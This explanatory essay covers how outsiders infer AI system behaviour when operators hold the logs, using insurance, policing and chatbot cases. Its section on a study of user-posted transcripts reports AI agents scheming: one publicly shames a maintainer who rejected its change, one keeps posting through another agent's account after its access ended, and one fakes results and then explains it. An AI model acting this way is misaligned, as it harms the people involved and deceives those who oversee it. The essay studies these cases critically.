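# How outsiders learn what a deployed AI system does when its operator controls the evidence

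## What operators can withhold and what outsiders try to prove

Most of the traces an AI system leaves stay with its operator, the organisation that runs it. The operator might be an insurer that scores claims, a police force that drafts reports with a language model, an army that ranks targets or a company that offers a chatbot to the public. It keeps the logs, controls access to the system and employs the people who know how it behaves. An outsider is anyone who wants to know how the system behaves but has no right of their own to inspect it, such as a reporter, an academic, a lawyer or, very often, an affected party. Affected parties are the people the system acted on or made decisions about, including its users. Outsiders work from evidence such as patients' letters, hospital statistics, leaked memos, satellite pictures and recovered files, each of which can settle some questions about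 a system while leaving others unanswered.

### Five levels of claim

Take an invented case. A woman of eighty is in a nursing home after breaking her hip. On her sixteenth day there, her insurer writes that it will stop paying. She believes that a computer program cut her off. That belief bundles together several claims, and they need different evidence:

1. An event happened. The insurer stopped paying on day sixteen, and the letter is enough to prove it.
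2. An AI system took part. The insurer ran a program that predicted how long she would need to stay. A nurse who saw the printout could establish this.
3. The system's output changed the result. Without the prediction, the insurer would have gone on paying. Her own file may not settle this, however complete it is, because the claim concerns something that did not happen. She needs a comparison, for instance with similar patients whose reviewers never saw a prediction.
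4. It happens at a certain rate. Out of every hundred patients whose stay the program predicted, the insurer wrongly cut off some number. Neither her case nor fifty like it will give that number.
5. It happens for a reason, or the operator knew. Perhaps managers had learned that the predictions ran short and kept the program because it saved money. Evidence for that sits mostly in the insurer's own emails and minutes.

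The order only roughly reflects difficulty. For example, a leaked memo can show what managers knew about a fault without showing how many patients it affected.

People often treat evidence for one level as evidence for the next. Since 2023, the estate of Gene B. Lokken and other patients have been suing UnitedHealth Group, a large US insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. All were members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people. There is little dispute that the program helped manage these stays. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's lawyers wrote that staff use it to plan discharges and to help set the dates on which they review a patient's coverage. They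 deny the third level, writing that only physicians refuse coverage and that the physicians do not rely on the program. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the judge left that question for later in the case. Even if the physician who refuses coverage never looks at the prediction, the program might change the date of the refusal by helping to set the date of the review. Finding out would require comparing the review schedules of many patients.

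The judge also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the contractor that runs the program. But UnitedHealth began using the contractor's staff, procedures and software at the same time, in July 2019. The increase is decent evidence that the new arrangement raised refusals, but it does little to show which part was responsible.

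The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth Group alleges a "90% error rate" in its opening paragraph. Many pages later, it bases that figure on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that more than 90 percent of refusals are reversed on appeal. The share of appeals that patients win does not measure how many of all decisions were wrong. BenefitsPRO (2023), a trade publication, had already reported both the reversals and the error rate in one sentence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of lawsuits over automated systems, later repeated that public reporting indicates "a roughly 90 percent error rate". UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and adds that the figure seems to describe the whole market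 rather than its own plans.

The missing number is the denominator, the total number of uses or cases, without which a count of failures gives no rate. The think tank FREOPP reports that when insurers refused requests to approve treatment in advance, patients appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals and won about four in five of those appeals. Out of 1,000 refusals, that is 115 appeals and about 92 wins. Nobody has reviewed the other 885, so even if every appeal ruling was correct, the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent. Measuring how often insurers' decisions as a whole go wrong requires the total number of requests, including those approved. At the 7.7 percent refusal rate that FREOPP reports, 1,000 refusals come from about 13,000 requests, and 92 is 0.7 percent of those. FREOPP argues that the appeals are still damning, since a process that loses four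 times in five "is not a close call". That is fair for the refusals that patients appealed, but patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and none of these figures shows which refusals involved an AI system.

(The patients' lawyers have a denominator problem of their own. For their statement that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, they cite an analysis of marketplace plans under the Affordable Care Act, whose members are mostly too young for Medicare.)

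### What a piece of evidence is worth

The 90% figure passed from a court filing to the press and then to a scholarly paper, and it looked better supported at each step even though nobody had measured anything new. Sources are independent when their errors have no common origin, so these three publications count as one source. Two patients in different states who keep their own records and have never heard of each other come much closer to being independent.

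A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the woman with the broken hip learns that her insurer stopped paying on the very day the program had predicted, and that this would happen in 60 cases out of 100 if the program drove the decision and in 20 out of 100 if doctors decided unaided. The ratio is 3, which is modest support. People forget the 20, which is higher when the program is more accurate, because accurate predictions will often agree with doctors who never saw them. Her letter from the insurer proves that the payments stopped, but it is no evidence that the program changed the result. She would have received it either way, so its ratio for that claim is 1.

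Provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence came from and who has handled it. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted several hours of video in which he scrolled through his ChatGPT conversations. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that the chatbot affirmed his suspicions in these chats, including that his mother was monitoring him, but that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing her or himself. Provenance matters here because Soelberg chose what to film. Such a conversation may never have taken place, or he may not have posted it.

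### How operators restrict observation

Operators have at least eight ways to keep an outsider from seeing what a system did.

- Refusing access: Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over the full history of her son's chats.
- Classification: a government can classify the records of a military system, and US freedom-of-information law then exempts them from release.
- Trade secrecy: Meta withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model "for competitive reasons".
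- Contract terms: a researcher who collects a system's outputs automatically may break its terms of service and face a legal claim.
- Deletion: Canadian visa officers used spreadsheets of applicants' details, produced with a tool called Chinook, that the immigration department deleted daily.
- Redaction: METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages of a risk report that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, could read and that Anthropic cut from the public version.
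- Narrow scope: UnitedHealth asked the Minnesota court to exclude documents from before July 2019, which would have removed the "before" from any before-and-after comparison. The judge ordered it to go back to January 2017.
- Selective release: OpenAI, defending itself over the suicide of the sixteen-year-old Adam Raine, drew on his chat history to argue that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

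Selective release, or selective disclosure, means that a party with an interest in how the evidence looks releases only part of it. That part can be accurate. OpenAI's count, for example, may be exact, but it doesn't show what the chatbot wrote in its other replies.

Deletion is the hardest of these to undo, because a judge can order a company to lift a redaction but cannot recover a draft that nobody saved. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that writes a police report from a camera's audio. The officer edits the text and pastes it into the report, and the original draft disappears when the officer closes the window. EFF, a digital-rights group that investigated the product in 2025, quotes the product manager explaining that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon manager compared the tool to a word processor,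 since nobody asks an officer to keep every draft typed on one. EFF replies that Draft One mixes two authors' text while a word processor holds only one author's, and EFF has the better argument here. If a report written with Draft One contains a false sentence, the surviving text does not show whether the officer or the model wrote it. That text therefore cannot support attribution, which is the inference from a trace or an effect to the system or organisation that produced it.

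Draft One also shows that the operator may know less than its supplier. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County requires a disclosure line in each report written with the tool, so it was able to find more than 3,000 from about four months. Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find such reports for a journalist until Axon, the supplier, exported the data from its own internal tracking.

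### Seven kinds of unequal access

Cen and colleagues sort the imbalance by what the outsider lacks. They name seven things:

- models, which can mean the internal weights, the outputs or just an interface for sending queries;
- data, from the original training text to human feedback and test sets;
- documentation of design decisions;
- logs of what the system did in use;
- expertise;
- compute, the processing power needed to test or rebuild a model;
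- infrastructure, the tooling that makes such work practical.

They add that public debate has dwelt on models and data, and that expertise, compute and infrastructure matter greatly too.

Expertise, compute and infrastructure are also the things an outsider can replace most fully. With money and time, a newsroom can hire a statistician, rent processors and write its own tools. An outsider can make up for lack of access to the model only in part. If the public can use the system, a researcher can too. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a review by the US government agency NTIA, accepts that inputs and outputs alone may be enough to show unlawful discrimination. But the company may have changed the model since the event in question, and an insurer's internal tool has no public interface. Without the training data, an outsider can search public datasets and infer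 the rest.

Outsiders who can't get a system's documentation can turn to patents and published papers, but these describe a method, and the system as built can depart from it. Even documentation can leave things out. When auditors read the source code of FST, a DNA-matching program, they found a design choice that its documentation had not revealed and that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Courts seldom order that kind of access. For TrueAllele, a similar program, Cen and colleagues count 21 refusals in 24 proceedings. Logs are even harder to replace, because a record of a past run exists only if somebody kept it. A chatbot user may have a copy of the transcript, but a patient usually has nothing comparable. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that people who asked for their nH Predict reports were told the information was proprietary. The company denies the allegation.

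Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so that rich documentation and enough compute might make up for a closed model. This is useful to a judge looking for a compromise, but less useful to an outsider without a judge, since the operator usually controls the documentation, data and logs as well as the model.

### Why operators keep records closed

Operators have some good reasons to withhold conversations. Users tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else, and a conversation can identify its author even with the name removed. When newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright asked for 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, the company objected, citing users' privacy. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the newspapers answered that a court order already bound everyone with access to confidentiality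 and that nobody had given OpenAI cause for concern in two years. OpenAI replied that, even under such an order, no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that the judge sided with the newspapers, holding that OpenAI had not shown how the logs endangered users' privacy under those protections. The privacy objection would have carried far more weight against publishing the logs. It also has some weight in the Adams case, because the estate is that of the mother, who never used ChatGPT, and OpenAI would be giving her heirs another person's conversations.

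Operators also cite security and intellectual property. NTIA warns that outside access can expose trade secrets and weaken the controls that prevent misuse of a system, and suggests interfaces that let researchers query a model without holding a copy. Armed forces face a more direct risk, because explaining how their software recognises a target tells the enemy what to hide. That is a strong reason to withhold the design of a system in current use, but a much weaker one for withholding the date of a strike or the number of people it killed. The burden of producing evidence can matter too. UnitedHealth objected that the employees involved in ending coverage number in the thousands, and the Minnesota judge took this into account. She also excused the company from producing the program's source code and data, though her reason was that they were not relevant to the contract claims.

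A good reason for withholding one record seldom justifies withholding all of them, and a third party can sometimes read what the public cannot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR told readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who accept that are trusting METR's judgement of what was important, though this takes less trust than relying on the four companies.

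## Drawing conclusions from silence and selected evidence

An outsider who asks for a record and gets nothing still learns something, because the operator could have answered. How much the outsider learns depends on how an operator with nothing to hide would have behaved. In 1981 two economists showed that, under strict conditions, an outsider can infer from silence everything that is being withheld.

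### Unraveling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The label may be vague but not false, since the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises "at least six", a sensible buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes that a box with no label is empty. The seller anticipates this and does best by writing the true number on every box.

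Economists call this unraveling, and the steps are easier to see with several operators. Suppose five insurers each have an audit of how often their claims software makes errors, and the rates are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. The public knows the five rates but not which insurer has which.

1. While all five keep quiet, the public assumes the average, 6 percent, of each of them. The insurer with 2 percent does better by publishing.
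2. The other four average 7 percent, so the insurers with 4 and 6 percent publish too.
3. The remaining two average 9 percent, so the one with 8 percent publishes.
4. The last insurer can stay silent, but everyone now knows that its rate is 10 percent.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version for a salesman who can hide any of his data but cannot misreport it. He never settles for less than his product deserves, because he can always get that much by disclosing everything. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so he could get more than the product deserves on some occasions only by getting less on others. He therefore always gets what it deserves, and his reports reveal everything that matters to the buyer.

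### Why operators stay silent anyway

Operators of AI systems do not disclose everything, so some of the conditions must fail in practice. One condition is that disclosure has no downside for the operator. But removing personal details from logs takes staff time, and a rival can learn from what an operator publishes. Suppose that publishing hurts an insurer as much as an extra 3.5 points on its error rate would. The best insurer still publishes. The insurer with a 4 percent error rate does not, because the four silent insurers average 7 percent and publishing would gain it only 3 points. A silent insurer's error rate could then be anywhere from 4 to 10 percent.

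*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can still occur when disclosing has a cost, provided very bad outcomes are common enough. If the worst of the five insurers had a rate of 40 percent instead of 10, the other four would all pay to disclose theirs so that the public didn't confuse them with it.

Outsiders may also not know whether the evidence exists. Milgrom concedes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but few outsiders can check an operator's servers to do the same. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) study managers who sometimes have nothing to release and cannot prove it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the simple example of a product test that is occasionally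 inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent, and buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or the test was inconclusive.

The doubt need not be large. Let q be the share of operators that have no record. The others have records whose quality ranges evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best, and they hide any record below some cut-off t. An operator exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so t must equal the average quality that outsiders infer from silence. With no disclosure cost, the equation that Bertomeu and colleagues adapt from Jung and Kwon becomes

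q(½ − t) = (1 − q)t²/2, which gives t = √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of operators have no record, the third of the others with the worst records hide them. If only 1 in 100 has no record, the worst 9 percent of the others still hide theirs. Out of 1,000 operators, that is 10 with no record and 90 hiding a bad one. Routine deletion increases the share of operators with no record. Because Draft One discards its drafts by default, a police force that happened to keep a damaging draft could plausibly deny having one.

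Outsiders can sometimes undo this with evidence of their own. Jung and Kwon found that when investors learn bad news independently, managers may respond with information showing that the situation is less bad than investors feared. That response also proves that the managers had been holding the information. OpenAI's count of the times ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help became public in a similar way. A documented accusation may therefore lead an operator to release records that it would not release in response to a request alone.

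*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unraveling can also stop when the audience has only a few choices. For example, an employer might be willing to sign with any insurer whose error rate it expects to be below 7 percent. If all five insurers stay silent, the employer expects 6 percent and will sign with any of them, so even the best has no reason to publish. Something similar may be happening among AI developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

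Finally, the audience may be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they predicted the receivers' reactions accurately. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People dealing with an AI operator seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a withheld record contained.

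### What one refusal is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks, perhaps from past audits of similar operators, that an operator's system has a 30 percent chance of misbehaving. Suppose also that guilty operators always refuse to release their logs. Out of 1,000 such operators, all 300 guilty ones refuse. If 20 percent of the 700 innocent ones also refuse, that adds 140, so 300 of the 440 refusals come from guilty operators. A refusal then raises the probability of misbehavior from 30 to 68 percent. If 90 percent of innocent operators refuse, the probability rises only to 32 percent (300 out of 930), and the outsider has learned almost nothing.

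The likelihood ratio is 5 when innocent operators refuse 20 percent of the time and about 1.1 when they refuse 90 percent of the time. A refusal alone could raise the probability of guilt from 30 to 95 percent only if no more than about 2 percent of innocent operators would refuse, and very few requests are easy enough to grant for that to be true.

For many questions about AI systems, the 90 percent case is probably closer to the truth. The companies that Wan and colleagues scored averaged about 41 points out of 100, and how people use the released models, and with what effect, was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Unless nearly all of the companies have something to hide on that subject, silence about it is weak evidence against any one of them. Some of the silence may come from lack of effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably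 higher.

Outsiders can learn a little more when a company stops releasing something. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The earlier disclosure makes it hard to argue that the company can't measure them, but the omission doesn't show that the new figures are bad.

Outsiders can learn more from a refusal if they ask for something that an operator with nothing to hide would probably release. Almost any company will refuse to hand over its source code or a million private conversations, whatever they contain. Far fewer have an innocent reason to withhold the date of a system's last update, or to stop an expert bound by confidentiality from counting failures. Outsiders also learn much more when an operator that released its logs in nine earlier disputes refuses in the tenth than when an operator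 that never releases anything refuses again.

Outsiders can apply the same test when a company cuts passages from an outside reviewer's report, by asking how often an innocent operator would make such cuts. Courts can go further and draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence.

### Bounding a rate when logs are missing

A guilty operator can often do better by releasing a flattering selection of evidence than by staying silent. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time to review only some of a salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. So if a company picks ten flawless transcripts from a million, they are nearly worthless as evidence of reliability, because even a poor system would probably produce that many.

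To find out how much a selection leaves open, an outsider can work out the best and worst cases for the part that is missing. The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach for missing data in 1989, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose an operator has 100 logs and releases 30, of which 3 show a failure. Then

true failure rate = 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × (failure rate of the withheld logs).

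The withheld logs could contain no failures or nothing but failures, so the true rate lies between 3 and 73 percent. The width of that range, 70 points, is simply the share of logs that are missing. (The range of 9 to 98 percent for wrongly refused insurance requests came from the same arithmetic.)

More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. If the operator released 300 logs out of 1,000 and 30 showed a failure, the range would still be 3 to 73 percent. Manski distinguishes this problem, which persists however large the sample is, from the imprecision of small samples. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the unreleased logs, can narrow the range.

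The ranges can be so wide that researchers are tempted to ignore them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of a US election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4 percent of respondents favored Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people approached responded. Without assumptions about the rest, the poll showed only that his support was between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people in each demographic group who don't respond have the same preferences as those who do. Manski warns more generally that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

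Here is what some assumptions do to the range for the 100 logs:

| Assumption about the 70 missing logs | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 73% |
| They fail at least as often as the released logs | 10% to 73% |
| Their failure rate is at most 20 points higher than that of the released logs | 3% to 24% |
| An automatic schedule deleted 60 of them regardless of content, and the operator is withholding the other 10 | 7.5% to 32.5% |
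| They fail exactly as often as the released logs | 10% |

The last assumption is the most convenient and, when the operator chose what to release, the least believable. Someone other than the operator can test it directly by drawing a random sample from the withheld logs. Even 20 logs drawn this way are better evidence of the true failure rate than any number of logs the operator picks. If 20 logs drawn from the 70 include 8 failures, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, and the estimated failure rate for all 100 logs becomes 31 percent, give or take about 13 points.

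Outsiders are safer assuming only that the withheld logs are no better than the released ones. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) makes a similar point about medical data, which are less likely to be complete for sicker patients. The assumption is usually reasonable for an operator with a reputation to protect, but it could fail if the operator released exactly the logs that people had complained about. Outsiders can ask who chose the logs and by what rule. They can also look for users who kept copies of withheld conversations and check whether these conversations contain fewer failures than the released ones.

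Assuming a limit on the gap between the failure rates in withheld and volunteered logs lowers the top of the range, but the limit needs evidence to support it. For polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest following up people who did not respond and comparing the results with those of the election. For an AI operator, the equivalent would be an earlier dispute in which a court made the operator hand over all its logs. If the failure rate was 15 percentage points higher in the withheld logs than in the volunteered ones, a limit of 20 points is defensible for that operator, provided neither the system nor the operator's habits have changed much.

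Outsiders can use dates to test the assumption about automatic deletion. If the deletion schedule predates the dispute and removed every log that reached a certain age, the 40 surviving logs may be typical of all 100. They contain between 3 and 13 failures, which gives the range in the table. But if the deleted logs came from an older version of the system, the surviving logs show only how the newer version behaves.

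These ranges also depend on knowing that there were 100 logs. If an operator releases 30 logs and nobody outside knows the total, the true rate could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. An operator can disclose the total without exposing any conversations, so outsiders should ask for it first.

### Counting sources that share an origin

An outsider who cannot get the logs may look for witnesses instead. Suppose there is a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that an insurer orders its reviewers to follow a program's predictions. Three case managers then each say that it does. Suppose each would say so 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If their statements are independent, the ratios multiply to 64. The odds become 64 to 9, and the probability rises to 88 percent.

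Now suppose that none of the three ever saw such an order and all are repeating what one manager said at a briefing. Once one of them has spoken, the other two would say the same thing whether or not it was true, so their statements have a ratio of 1. The odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent. The outsider has the same three statements in both cases, and the odds differ only because of how the witnesses got their information.

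Partial dependence between witnesses weakens their combined evidence more than one might expect. If the second and third witnesses each have an even chance of repeating the first, each agrees with the first 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 60 percent of the time if it is false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5, and the probability that it is true comes to 50 percent.

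The obvious way to check whether witnesses' accounts are independent is to ask each witness how they know. A shared mistake, like the "90% error rate" in the UnitedHealth case, also suggests a common source, because people who learn something separately rarely get the same detail wrong.

Evidence from the operator can also share an origin. If three research teams analyse the same 30 released logs, they can catch one another's arithmetic errors, but all three depend on the operator's selection, so their agreement is no evidence about the other 70. The same applies to repeated refusals. Treating two refusals as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise a 30 percent suspicion to 91 percent. If both follow from one company policy, the correct figure is still 68 percent, the same as after one refusal. Another refusal adds evidence only if the operator had to make a new decision,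 for example because a court order had removed its privacy objection.

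## Testimony and records from affected people

An operator can choose which logs to release, but not who read its letters or used its chatbot, so affected people hold some of the few records it has not filtered. Their evidence is still selective, because each person sees only their own case and those who speak up differ from those who don't.

### What an affected person can see

The woman with the broken hip can report what her nursing home told the insurer, what the insurer answered and on which day, and how the answer affected her. Her account is good evidence that the event happened. A chatbot user saw the whole exchange on her screen, so her account also leaves little doubt that an AI system took part.

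Neither of them can see the rule that turned the input into the output. Suppose the insurer stopped paying for the woman on day sixteen and for her roommate, who has the same fracture, on day thirty. She may conclude that the program penalizes people over eighty, but the two patients differ in dozens of ways, and her age may not be the reason. An interviewer should still record her theory, because it may suggest which comparison to run. She also can't see how often this happens to other patients or what the insurer's managers intended.

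Affected people also tend to notice errors in only one direction. Patients have a grievance when a program predicts too short a stay, but no reason to call a reporter when it predicts too long a stay and they get a few extra days of care. If a program is wrong by five days in either direction equally often, the complaints about it will look the same as complaints about a program that always predicts too short a stay.

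### Asking without leading

The wording of a question can change what a witness remembers. In a 1974 experiment reported in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later, 32 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second remembered seeing broken glass, though there was none in the film.

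"When did the algorithm cut you off?" is a leading question. It presupposes that an algorithm made the decision, and by the next interview the interviewee may sincerely remember a nurse saying so. A careful interviewer starts with something like "Tell me what happened after you arrived" and lets the interviewee finish. The interviewer then asks who told them that, in what words, and how that person knew. The interviewer brings up the algorithm last, if at all, and records the conversation so that other people can check who mentioned it first.

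It also helps to ask questions whose answers could contradict the account, such as whether a doctor examined her that week or whether anyone had warned her earlier. The interviewer should speak to witnesses separately and, where possible, before they compare accounts. A patients' group on Facebook is a good place to find witnesses, but its members will have read each other's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

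### Turning a memory into a record

A letter records the date and the stated reason in the operator's own words, so the operator can't easily dispute either. A screenshot is weaker, because anyone can edit a web page's text in a browser and capture the result. A link to a shared chat is better, because the page loads from the operator's servers. An export of the user's whole account is better still, since it dates the messages and includes the conversations that the user would rather not show. Users can also disclose selectively, and one alarming reply means little without the messages before it and any standing instructions the user gave the chatbot.

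People can also ask the operator for its records about them. European and British data-protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. If a computer alone made a significant decision about them, they can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. Drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud relied on this right. Uber answered that its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement had been little more than symbolic. Few affected people manage to prove that software decided their case, and it took these drivers more than two years of litigation. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA gives patients a narrower right to the records that an insurer uses to make decisions about them.

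Even a reply with little information can be useful. If an insurer says that a physician made the decision but cannot produce a note by any physician, the patient has a dated record of that discrepancy.

### Transcripts that users post

Some affected people publish their records without being asked. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, gathered such posts from X to see whether AI systems scheme outside the laboratory. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that the system conceals something from the people overseeing it and has goals that differ from those of its users or developers. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behavior, which may show only concealment or only misaligned goals.

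They worked in four steps:

1. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and carried an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. That left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text in the images and scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. For a 5, a post needs a screenshot or transcript (the record of a conversation or run) that a scheming-related reading explains better than a mundane one does. The evidence may still be partial, the behavior minor or the source somewhat doubtful. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
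4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

The abstract's term "transcripts" is a generous description of the 183,420 posts, which are simply those the cheap model let through. Only about one in 205 of them went on to score 5 or more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored above 6.

One incident scored 8. An AI agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. This case is much stronger than a lone screenshot. Shambaugh wrote his own account, the agent's post was public, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything of the kind. (The instructions came from someone with an interest in how they looked, but they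 fit the rest.)

To check the scoring, the researchers selected 52 posts and compared the model's scores with those of two human experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between the model and their consensus. That is respectable, but 52 posts are too few to reveal rare mistakes, which matter when the model has to reject more than 99 percent of what it reads. If it wrongly passed 1 in 400 of the unsuitable posts, more than 450 of the 895 would be errors. The comparison also tests only whether the model reads a screenshot as an expert would, and a fake screenshot can fool an expert.

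### Why the count rose

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. That jump is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it could plausibly be explained by more posting, more use of the systems, forgery or a change in the systems' behavior.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues use two controls for posting volume. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Dividing the 4.9-fold increase by the larger of these leaves an increase of about 2.9-fold, so a general rise in complaining explains only part of the increase. The controls do not account for changes in what people post. After a few stories of disobedient agents go viral, other users may start attaching proof to complaints they would previously have posted without it, which would raise the scores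 even if the systems behaved exactly as before.

Neither control measures how much people used AI agents, which the companies' logs would show, and this is probably the biggest gap. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released more capable agentic models during the five months. An agent that ignores an instruction may delete a folder, which is far more likely to end up on X than a bad answer from a chatbot that does the same. If people gave agents three times as many tasks in February as in October, a constant failure rate would account for everything the first control leaves unexplained.

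Forgery is less plausible as the main cause. Fakes would have to make up about 200 of the last month's 319 incidents to explain the remaining increase. The researchers told the scoring model to give lower scores to memes, advertisements and implausible claims, which should remove clumsy fakes but not good ones. When a use of the data requires more certainty, they suggest contacting the people who made the posts. Share links, which they consider impossible to doctor, would allow another test. If incidents documented by links rose as fast as those documented by screenshots, forgery could not be driving the trend.

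The remaining explanation is a real change in behavior, which is consistent with the data but not established by them. The researchers reach much the same view, and add that their count is almost certainly too low because many users never post and many professionals are not free to.

Individual transcripts are more useful than the trend. In one, an agent whose access to the chat service Discord had ended kept posting through another agent's account. If the record is genuine, that one case proves that this can happen in ordinary use. Transcripts are much weaker evidence of why it happened. Many posted incidents end with a confession, such as a coding agent's explanation that it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". A language model will supply a plausible reason for its conduct when a user demands one, whether or not that reason influenced what it did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues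 give the same warning about the reasoning that models display. They also concede that the most damaging incidents, such as a command that wiped two and a half years of students' submissions, may have been simple misunderstandings.

### Patients who appeal and patients who don't

The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict have a similar problem, because their best figures come from people who chose to appeal. Their complaint alleges that about 0.2 percent of patients appeal a refusal and that more than 90 percent of those appeals succeed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals, with 180 succeeding and 20 failing. The share of refusals that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to 99.98 percent, if every unappealed refusal was mistaken.

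Neither figure is reliable, but better ones would not help much, since even FREOPP's far higher appeal rate left a range of 9 to 98 percent. The problem is self-selection. A family with a lawyer, a cooperative doctor and a strong case will appeal, but a patient who is confused, exhausted or already well enough to go home often won't.

An outsider could avoid this problem by starting from nursing homes instead of patients. When Medicare Advantage coverage is about to end, the home has to give the patient a written notice, normally at least two days beforehand, so it should have copies for everyone, including the people who never complained. With the patients' consent, a researcher could draw notices at random from a group of homes and ask independent doctors to review the files. The reviews would give an error rate for those homes. To find out whether the program caused the errors, the researcher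 would also need its predictions.

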